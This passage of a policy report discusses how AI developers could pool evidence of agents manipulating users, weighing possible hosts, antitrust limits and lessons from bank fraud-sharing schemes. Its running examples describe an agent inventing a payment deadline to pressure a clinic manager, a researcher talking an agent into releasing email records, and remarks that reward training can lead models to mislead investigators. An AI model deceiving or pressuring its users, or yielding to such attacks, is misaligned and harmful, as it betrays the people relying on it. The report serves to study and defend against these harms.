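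CISA and the Treasury launched the Gold Eagle software in August. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that it receives vulnerability reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system. This process would not help with an invented deadline, because the clinic has no flawed software to patch.

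Gold Eagle would also be an awkward host for evidence from private conversations. The order behind it involved the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Their help makes sense for flaws in power stations and hospitals, but people might be alarmed to learn that accounts of their sessions with an assistant go to a body that includes military and intelligence agencies. The records would not include names, but users would have to take that on trust.

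Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Meserole asked for clear rules on when information a firm voluntarily gives an agency could become public. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the charter of a new federal forum omits the liability protections its predecessor offered.

The administration's approach was still changing in the autumn. On October 4, President Trump announced an AI task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It did not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of this kind of exchange (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). In November the task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security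 information (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026), but it adopted no rule. It has separate subcommittees on incident reporting and law enforcement, which could leave a company unsure who will see its report.

International commitments are looser still. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. Alerts limited to serious incidents would miss most manipulation tactics, which tend to do a little harm in each of many sessions.

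### A host that cannot punish

In aviation, it mattered who received safety reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of unsafe situations, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for most of the system.

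A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts read the report. They may call the pilot for details, and they warn the FAA or others if the hazard is urgent. NASA then removes names and other identifying details, returns the identification slip to the pilot, and puts selected reports in a public database.

An AI pool could use several parts of this procedure. The host could keep a developer's name just long enough to ask about an odd entry, then delete the name. A regulator could help pay for the host without seeing who contributed what. A university or public research institute could take NASA's role, as long as it neither regulates AI companies nor sells AI.

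SAFE's supporters also cite NASA's system as their model, but they combine it with accident investigation, which NASA's system does not do. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent is its "flight recorder", and that security experts should have access to it after an accident. NASA's system works mainly from written accounts. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents with the help of flight recorders.

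The difference matters for users because an agent's trace may contain everything they confided to it, whereas a flight recorder stores the crew's voices and the aircraft's movements. NASA's example supports sending the host a written description, but not the trace.

### Closed pool or open publication

Developers can also publish their findings instead of sharing them through a host. Anthropic has published several ways of jailbreaking models, and OpenAI issues reports on people who misuse its systems. Anyone can read published findings, including small companies that no members-only pool would admit, and outsiders can check the evidence. A user who reads that agents sometimes invent deadlines can call the supplier to confirm a deadline before paying.

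A closed pool has advantages when the information would help an attacker. If a certain phrase makes agents hand over email, publishing it before the flaw is fixed puts users at risk. Members can also be franker with a few engineers than with journalists, and can send a warning before they are sure of it, whereas a public report has to get past the company's lawyers first. Each extra reader also adds to the risk that someone will recognise a person in the evidence, such as the manager of a clinic.

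The two can work together. The Forum has arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a paper with 34 authors, proposes a larger scheme. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive standard reports of flaws and pass them to every affected party, such as model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of a flaw after a delay, which the centre could set to leave time for repairs.

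Each report would explain how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears for relevant prompts, much like the figure of 31 in 100 reruns in the clinic's record. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept reports of safety problems as well as security holes, so their centre could accept a report of an invented deadline, which SAFE's draft would leave out.

Secrecy makes more sense for attacks on agents than for manipulation by agents. An attacker can copy a hidden instruction the day it becomes public. But an agent that invents a deadline to pressure a user is using an old sales trick, and users can protect themselves only if they know about it. A pool could therefore withhold attack details until members have repaired their systems, and publish descriptions of how agents manipulate users as soon as the reports cover enough users to protect their identities. The exact trigger for the manipulation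 could stay under a stricter sharing label, since a company that wanted a pushier agent might find it useful.

Companies may resist disclosing manipulation by their own agents because it is more embarrassing than manipulation by outside attackers. If members alone decide what to publish, the pool could release plenty about outside attackers and very little about members' own agents. The host should decide instead, after giving the contributor a chance to correct errors or point out details that identify a user.

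### People outside the pool

Suppose the software firm that sells the clinic its purchasing agent runs an open model on its own servers. Only that firm has the trace of the session, not the model's developer, so a pool limited to the makers of large models would miss the case.

In an October 2026 memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, Matias and Zhang respond to New York's RAISE Act, which sets who must report based on the money and computing power used to train a model. They argue that this standard misses agents, whose risk depends more on how autonomously they act, where people use them and which tools they have. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the company that deploys it.

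The memo is about reporting to a state government, but its argument also applies to membership of a voluntary pool. The founders could admit any organisation that runs agents with access to payments, accounts or messages, whatever the size of the model. Small firms would need help to take part. Matias and Zhang recommend shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and a pool could supply a standard form and a detector, and charge dues on a sliding scale, as FS-ISAC does.

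Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. In a pool, an engineer on loan from one developer should not vet a rival's record or decide whether to publish a record about their own employer. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, can give a model an incentive to mislead investigators. A host that uses a model to vet records should have people check a sample of the model's decisions.

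Independent researchers often find problems that developers miss, but they have no good way to tell everyone affected. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that reporting channels are hard to find and not connected, so a report to one developer doesn't reach the others. Longpre and Appel add that similar systems often share the same flaw, and that some researchers stay silent because they lack legal protection. A pool could accept researchers' reports without making them members, and its members could promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules.

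The clinic manager has the weakest position. None of these arrangements would give her a seat, and the SAFE draft's duty to notify would probably not cover her, because it applies to affected organisations and data exposures. The host could at least run a public form where people report an agent that misled them, since a complaint like hers might be the only evidence of a tactic that every detector missed. The host could also give consumer groups places on its board, where they would see only repaired records.

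Records become harder to protect as membership widens, so some readers should see more than others. Companies that contribute could read the triggers and test their defences on invented sessions. Smaller firms and approved researchers could read the descriptions, and everyone else could read the public advice. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) already has labels for restricting information to different audiences.

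### Contributing, paying and leaving

The founders have to decide how much to require of members. The Forum's exchange is voluntary, while SAFE's draft would require members to report. For manipulation, a workable minimum would be for members to regularly report a count for each tactic on an agreed list and the number of sessions searched, even if they found nothing. Full tactic records could be voluntary at first, since they take much more work and reveal more about the contributor.

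Dues can pay for analysts, but a host that gets half its budget from one company will find it hard to question that company's counts. Capping each member's share of the budget would help, as would public or charitable funding.

A member might use a record to make its agents more manipulative, try to identify a user, or leak a rival's contribution to the press. Expulsion is a weak remedy because the member keeps whatever it has already read. The agreement should therefore keep the limits on use in force after a member leaves, and let the host suspend access while it investigates. Rivals should not be able to vote one another out, since they would gain from removing a competitor. An independent panel could decide instead, under rules that also satisfy competition law.

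A developer that leaves the pool can also reveal roughly how many cases it had reported. If the developer that counted 21 cases of the invented deadline left the pool of five, and the others' counts stayed the same, the published total would fall from 60 to about 39. Contributors should know about this risk before they join.

### Comparing the hosts

An independent host modelled on aviation's looks best for manipulation tactics. It could receive evidence from competing developers, companies that deploy agents and the public without belonging to any of them, but it would take the longest to set up. The Forum could act sooner by adding manipulation of users to its categories and letting an outside body publish the descriptions, though this would still leave out most companies that run agents.

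| Host | Independence | Coverage of manipulation | Speed | Protection of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style ISAC | Members govern it, so consumers have little say | Depends on membership; could include firms that deploy agents | Fast once analysts have vetted a report | TLP limits readers, but members must remove personal details first |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry-supported | Six large developers; attacks on agents fit, manipulation of users mostly doesn't | Already running; no published response times | Few readers, but no public account of how it handles user data |
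| SAFE (draft) | Promises neutral governance | Broad membership without Anthropic, OpenAI or Google at launch; centred on security incidents | Four business days for a first report | Confidential reports, but members must preserve full traces |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Balance between government and industry undecided | AI security threats | No launch date as of February 2026 | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | Government-run | Software vulnerabilities only | Built for rapid handling | Data safeguards unspecified at launch |
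| Aviation-style host | Separate from both regulator and industry | Could cover every kind of manipulation and take public reports | Slow to set up; urgent alerts possible afterwards | Strong if it receives descriptions and deletes identifying details |
| Open publication | Each developer chooses what to release | Anyone can read it, but embarrassing cases may stay hidden | Slow, because of legal review and time for repairs | Needs the most thorough removal of personal details |

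## Keeping the exchange within competition law

Competition law would apply even if an independent host ran the exchange, because it covers information that competitors share through a third party as well as directly.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Federal agencies and states can bring cases, but private plaintiffs bring most of them and receive three times their losses if they win. A pool's lawyers therefore have to consider what a customer might allege as well as what officials think.

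### Two tests for agreements among rivals

Courts condemn some agreements outright, whatever their purpose, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefited competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

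Courts usually judge information exchange under the rule of reason. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanging prices is not automatically illegal. Courts consider how many companies share the market, and how recent, specific and confidential the information is. A few large companies can coordinate with less information than hundreds of small ones would need. Since there are few leading AI developers, those that pool evidence have to be especially careful about what they circulate.

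An exchange among cement manufacturers is closer to what a pool would do. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers at once and, if prices rose, took all of it at the guaranteed price. The manufacturers began sharing reports of these contracts. In Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States (1925), the Supreme Court allowed this exchange, which helped the manufacturers prevent fraud and left each free to act on the reports as it chose.

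By the same reasoning, developers should be able to warn one another about a payee that tricks their agents. The comparison is weaker when an agent pressures its own user, because the developers would then be discussing faults in their own products.

A concern for safety does not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. A pool would be easier to defend if the developers could show that the exchange helps each of them build a more trustworthy agent and that they still compete on trustworthiness.

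### What the pool could carry

| Material | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the invented deadline, or of a defence against it | Low | It is technical and doesn't help anyone set prices or plan sales |
| The number of cases for each named product | Medium | It shows how well a rival's product works and may hint at how many people use it |
| Customer numbers, release dates or prices | High | Rivals could use them to predict one another's moves |
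| A joint decision to drop a customer or delay a model | High | It is an agreement on conduct, which a court may condemn outright |

Counts are harder to share safely than descriptions. To interpret a count, the host also needs the number of sessions searched, because 20 cases in four million sessions is a much lower rate than 20 in forty thousand. But a rival that saw a developer's monthly session total would learn how much business the product does. The host could collect both numbers and publish only a combined rate, or use secure aggregation so that it never sees any one developer's figures.

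Sharing counts for each product could also weaken competition. If a developer learned that every rival's agents invent deadlines as often as its own, it might decide it could leave the problem alone without losing customers. A combined rate would reveal less about each rival, though a developer could still compare its own rate with the combined one.

A description of a tactic that seems harmless can still reveal a developer's business plans. For example, a record of a tactic found "in testing of the model due in March" discloses a release date. So the reviewer should check each record for business plans as well as personal details before sending it.

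Advice about defences can also turn into a joint decision. Suppose the pool reports that a one-hour payment delay prevents most harm from invented deadlines. Each developer can decide on its own to add one. But if the members agree that none of their agents will offer instant payment, they have given up a feature they could compete on. The membership agreement should state that each developer decides alone how to respond.

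### A withdrawn safety zone as a test

In 1993 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out conditions under which they would normally not challenge exchanges of price and cost information among health-care providers. Lawyers in other industries came to rely on them too. The conditions are a useful rough test for sharing counts of manipulation, although these are not prices. The table applies them to the earlier example of five developers with 60 cases between them, and to a pool of three large developers that share live data.

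| Condition | Five developers, quarterly counts | Three large developers, live data |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Pass, with an independent host | Pass, with an independent host |
| At least five contributors to each statistic | Pass | Fail |
| No contributor supplies more than 25 percent | Fail: one supplied 21 of the 60 cases, or 35 percent | Fail: at least one must supply a third or more |
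| Data more than three months old | Pass only if the host waits | Fail |
| Recipients can't identify one contributor's figures | Doubtful: four could work out the fifth's | Fail: two could work out the third's |

The five developers could meet the 25 percent limit if new contributors added 24 cases, since 21 is a quarter of 84. The three developers could not meet it however they divided the cases.

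Under the age condition, a count covering January to March would be delayed until July. That delay would be tolerable for a rare tactic, which needs a long reporting period anyway, but far too long for a warning. The host could send descriptions of tactics immediately and hold back the counts.

The pool would not be illegal just because it failed the test, since a court would still weigh its effects. But passing no longer gives the reassurance it once did, because the Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A department official had argued that algorithms can draw useful conclusions about competitors even from old and aggregated data, and AI developers are unusually good at building such algorithms.

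### Why a host is no protection in itself

Agri Stats collects data from meat processors and sends them detailed industry reports. The Justice Department sued it in 2023, alleging that its reports helped chicken, pork and turkey processors restrict supply and raise prices. The reports covered prices, costs and output. They did not name the processors, but according to the complaint, the processors could often work out which figures belonged to whom. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

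The lawsuit was against the aggregator itself, so a pool's host could be sued too. An independent host helps only if it filters what it receives. It should reject prices and sales plans, and should not produce rankings that let members identify one another.

Who can see the results also matters. The complaint alleged that Agri Stats sold its reports to processors but refused to sell them to meat buyers. A pool that publishes its descriptions and combined rates would give users the same facts that developers get. A business choosing an agent could then ask each supplier how it keeps its agent from inventing deadlines, which would give suppliers another way to compete.

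### What the existing protections cover

Companies once had similar worries about sharing signs of cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts. The agencies reasoned that technical facts about an attack differ greatly from prices or business plans. The same distinction supports sharing descriptions of manipulation tactics, but the statement covers only cybersecurity and does not bind private plaintiffs.

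Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cybersecurity threat, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

Whether the act covers a manipulation tactic depends on what the tactic threatens. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The researcher who talked the agent Ash into handing over 124 email records threatened the confidentiality of data, so developers could probably share his method under the exemption.

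The invented deadline is much harder to fit within the exemption, so a developer should assume it isn't covered. The act covers methods that lead a legitimate user to unwittingly defeat a security control, as phishing emails do, and a lawyer could argue that the clinic manager's approval step was such a control. But the agent had permission to use the clinic's system, and the manager stood to lose money, not data.

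Before sharing, a company also has to remove any information it knows is personal and not directly related to the threat. This duty is too weak for a pool of manipulation tactics, because if an agent exploited a user's bereavement, the bereavement would be directly related to the threat and could stay in the record. The act also doesn't relax European data protection law.

This protection is temporary. Congress let the act expire on September 30, 2025, then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026. A House draft from June would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Members of a pool that relied on the act would have to check that it was in force each time they exchanged records.

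The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers less protection but applies even without a cyberattack. It directs courts to judge joint research by its effects instead of condemning it outright. If the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages, plus legal costs.

The research act covers collecting, exchanging and analysing "research or production information", which could include records of how agents manipulate people. It does not cover agreements that restrict what a partner sells, or exchanges of information on sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. Just Security argues that the act rarely helps AI developers because its protection depends on a formal contract, which does not suit fast-moving research. This matters less for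 a standing pool, whose members would sign an agreement anyway.

Developers in a pool could also describe their plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. According to Felstead, the department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does intend to sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply describes only the department's present intentions, and it does not stop private lawsuits. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

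The procedure has worked for a similar exchange. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. Participants could not share prices or future business plans, or recommend for or against particular suppliers' products. A pool could adopt the same limits. Reviews often take months, which would be too long in an emergency, but a new pool could seek one while its members were still negotiating the rules.

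### The missing guidelines

Until recently, companies could consult general guidelines the two agencies issued in 2000 on collaboration among competitors. These gave some assurance to partners with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and to joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. Neither rule would have helped the largest AI developers much, but the guidelines also explained how officials would weigh the benefits of working together.

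The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they asked for comments on a replacement, due April 24. Their questions covered information and data sharing, among other topics. Several research groups urged them to address AI security, but by the summer they had issued no guidance on it, according to Just Security.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about safety cooperation, and most of those it quoted still thought guidance would help. One suggested answering requests for business review letters promptly. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them. A pool with written rules would give enforcers specific terms to assess.

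### The dispute of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development of their most advanced systems. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day.

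OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

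According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This was much broader than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. The administration later called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build barriers against competitors.

In Buist v. Anthropic, filed on September 18, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They seek an injunction and triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers.

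*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The complaint describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. These are allegations, and a public statement of support for a slowdown is not necessarily an agreement to carry one out.

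The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals to hold back their products, which restricts output. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Sharing a description of a manipulation tactic, such as an invented deadline, does not restrict output, because a developer that receives it can still release its next model whenever it likes.

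A pool could still be drawn into such a dispute if its rules tied warnings to delays. Felstead discusses a proposal in which developers promise an outside auditor to pause certain work whenever any of their models fails a safety test. He warns that this may work like a joint restriction on output, because one company's failure would hold back the others. A manipulation pool would run a similar risk if it required every member to switch off its purchasing agents after a warning.

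Plaintiffs who sue AI developers over a slowdown in development may also ask for the pool's records, since many of the defendants would be members. The host should keep the pool's meetings separate from any talks about the pace of development, and each meeting should have an agenda, a lawyer present and minutes.

### Whether a pool needs an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that uncertainty about the law stops useful, legal work. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies directly. Small companies may have less time and money for legal review. Agency guidance would not remove this worry, because it cannot block private claims or cases under state law. The Buist lawsuit, which private plaintiffs brought within a week of Amodei's essay, supports that point, though it concerns a slowdown. The people who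 wrote the Just Security article helped develop an earlier version of the exemption now before Congress, so they have a stake in the argument.

Opponents reply that existing law can separate real safety work from collusion. Most of the experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and another worried that new technology would soon make a statute obsolete. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

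The main bill in Congress would do little for most manipulation tactics. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, with companion sponsors in the House. The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft or hostile use of AI by certain foreign countries;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
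- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or control an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or serves one of the named countries.

The invented deadline might count as loss of control, since the bill mentions both users and deceptive activity. But the clinic's manager could still refuse or cancel the payment, so a court might not consider her loss of control substantial. The developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a covered risk. A cautious lawyer would not rely on the bill to protect exchanges about ordinary sales pressure.

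Separate clauses of the bill cover exchanging information and agreeing to delay AI systems. Only agreements to delay require advance notice to the Justice Department. Congress could therefore protect the exchange of information without allowing joint delays, which are more controversial. The bill's list of forbidden exchanges is also shorter than the 2015 act's. It includes prices and costs but omits customer lists and plans for future competition, both of which Congress could restore.

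The bill's prospects were poor in the autumn. In September, Claims Journal reported, citing an unnamed source, that the measure had been added to the annual defence bill. It also reported that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

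Felstead proposes several other options. Congress could create an exemption for AI risks modeled on the one in the 2015 act, or amend the research act to allow some safety pauses. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research, publish a statement like the one from 2014, or invite AI companies to request business reviews. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but he wants these changes because uncertainty may still deter companies.

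A pool limited to tactic descriptions, defences and combined counts does not seem to need an exemption. A business review letter and a notice under the research act would address most of the remaining uncertainty without new legislation. If Congress does pass an exemption, explicitly covering deception of users would make it more useful to this pool.

### European rules

European law also separates agreements that are harmful by nature from those whose effects a regulator has to examine. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an information exchange can fall in the first group if it covers matters such as planned prices, future sales or future product features that matter to customers. The Commission can then find an infringement without showing that prices rose or quality fell.

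A single exchange may be enough to breach competition law. The Commission presumes that a company that receives a rival's sensitive plans and stays in the market takes them into account. The company can rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or reporting it to the authorities. If a tactic record contains a rival's release date, the recipient should therefore object promptly in writing, and the host should withdraw the record.

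Exchanging aggregated data is less risky if nobody can trace the figures to individual companies. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless, because that depends on how quickly the market changes. A three-month-old count may describe an AI model that its developer has already replaced, while data of the same age might still reveal current plans in a slower industry. The guidelines also cover exchanges through a third party, so using a host would not exempt a European pool from competition law, just as it would not exempt an American one.

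Companies can defend an exchange that restricts competition if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Necessity would be the hardest condition for a pool to meet, because developers need to know how a tactic such as an invented deadline works but can usually manage without knowing which rival's product produced it.

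Technical cooperation can break competition law, as it did among German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had also agreed on the sizes of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had avoided competing to clean better than the law required. It fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could likewise share ways to stop agents from inventing deadlines, but they could not agree on a rate of invented deadlines below which none of them would try to go.

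## Acting on a shared warning without punishing the wrong person

Members of a pool cannot safely agree on a joint response to a warning, so each developer has to choose its own. A developer that receives the repaired description of the invented deadline could test its agents for the tactic, advise its users, add a detector, restrict what its agents may do, or act against an account. The table ranks these responses by how much an error would harm a user, from least to most.

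| Response | Harm if the warning is wrong | What the developer should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Test its own agents on an invented session | Staff lose some time | A credible description |
| Give all users general advice | Some users doubt a genuine deadline and miss a good price | A positive test, or reports from several developers |
| Add a detector | Reviewers open harmless private sessions | A measured rate of false alarms |
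| Restrict the agent's permissions | Users wait for urgent payments or lose a feature | Cases in its own tests or traffic |
| Suspend or close an account | A person or business loses its agent, files and messages | Its own evidence about that account, and a human review |

Testing should come first because it puts no user at risk and can show whether the other steps are worth taking. The developer can run its agent on the invented session about a bakery's oven. Even if the agent invents no deadline in 100 runs, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 3 percent.

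In an emergency, a developer may have to restrict permissions before it has found any cases of its own. If a web page is making agents forward their users' email, the developer should block the page at once and check the details afterwards, because unblocking it is easy. Closing an account is harder to undo, since the owner may miss payments or lose customers before anyone admits the mistake.

Banks have shared warnings about their customers for decades, so their experience shows what such mistakes look like.

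### Britain's fraud database

Cifas is a British non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies. When a member finds evidence of fraud, it files a record, often called a marker, in the National Fraud Database, which other members check when they receive an application. According to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025 and prevented £2.4 billion in losses. That is about £5,400 a case, but the figure depends on estimates of what fraudsters would have taken and leaves out the harm to people wrongly recorded.

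Cifas members generally rely on legitimate interest under British data protection law, so they don't need the customer's consent. Cifas requires evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. A marker for a person's own fraud normally lasts six years. A member that finds a marker should investigate further before refusing the applicant.

Many of the people in the database are victims. *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025* (Lipson, 2026) reports that 54 percent of the 2025 cases were identity fraud, in which someone uses an innocent person's details. The share was 59 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (Cifas, 2026). Cifas puts victims in a separate category, which should lead members to check whether an applicant is the person named. A bank that refused every applicant who matched a record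 would often punish the victim.

People often learn about a marker only when a bank refuses or closes an account. They can ask Cifas for a copy of their record and complain to the member that filed it. If that fails, they can ask Cifas to review the marker, or they can take a complaint about the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. The ombudsman has ordered banks to remove markers from customers whose accounts received stolen money, because the banks had not shown that the customers knew where it came from.

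### Direct exchanges between American banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law, lets financial institutions contact one another directly about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. To qualify for its safe harbor from liability, they must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, renew the registration every year, and meet the section's other conditions. Over 6,100 participants were registered in fiscal 2024, according to a software vendor's guide, Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). In June 2026 FinCEN issued a fact sheet that explicitly included fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

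To share information under FinCEN's 2020 guidance, a bank needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to possible money laundering or terrorism. It did not have to conclude that the activity was suspicious, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Provides New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing*. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* adds that the recipient may use the information to decide whether to open or keep an account.

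The safe harbor also protects a bank that doesn't tell the customer about the exchange. A low threshold is reasonable when one bank is only asking another a question, but here someone can lose an account because of the answer without learning why.

American law is stricter about companies that sell reports on applicants. If a bank refuses to open an account because of such a report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to tell the applicant which company supplied it. The applicant can then dispute an error, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate.

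### Singapore's thresholds

Singapore's platform, COSMIC, has more safeguards. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. According to MAS's *Explanatory Brief for Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023), the banks may share customer information only to reduce the risks of money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. They are immune from civil suits if they share it with reasonable care, in good faith and within the set thresholds.

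Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* describes three ways for banks to share customer information. A bank can ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information to another bank, or put the customer on a watchlist that the others can see. Each requires a certain combination of red flags, such as payments that don't fit a company's business. Volunteering information requires stronger evidence than asking for it, according to The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore*. MAS keeps the exact thresholds secret so that criminals can't stay just below them.

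Rajah & Tann's *MAS Seeks Feedback on Requirements on FI-FI Information Sharing under COSMIC* (2023) summarises draft rules that require a bank receiving information to make and document its own risk assessment. The bank must discuss its concerns with a customer before putting them on the watchlist, unless this is impracticable. It must promptly remove an entry that was wrong or no longer meets the threshold. Wu's *MAS details information-sharing platform among banks to combat financial crime* reports that Alvin Tan, the minister presenting the law, told parliament that a bank should not end a customer relationship solely because of information from COSMIC.

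ASIFMA (2021), an association of financial firms in Asia, worried that giving customers a chance to explain themselves would tip off the criminals among them. MAS later advised against telling people they were on the watchlist, according to The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. A customer may therefore answer a bank's questions without knowing that the answers could lead to a warning visible to five other banks.

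The international Financial Action Task Force's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) assessed COSMIC's first year. The banks filed 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions, covering S$1.6 billion, closed 1,152 accounts, and placed 91 more customers under closer monitoring. According to *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026), the platform also helped detect two suspicious networks. These results show that the banks acted on what they shared, but the number of closed accounts doesn't show how many of the owners had done anything wrong.

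MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS is weighing the expansion against the risk of undue "de-risking", in which banks drop customers rather than assess them.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

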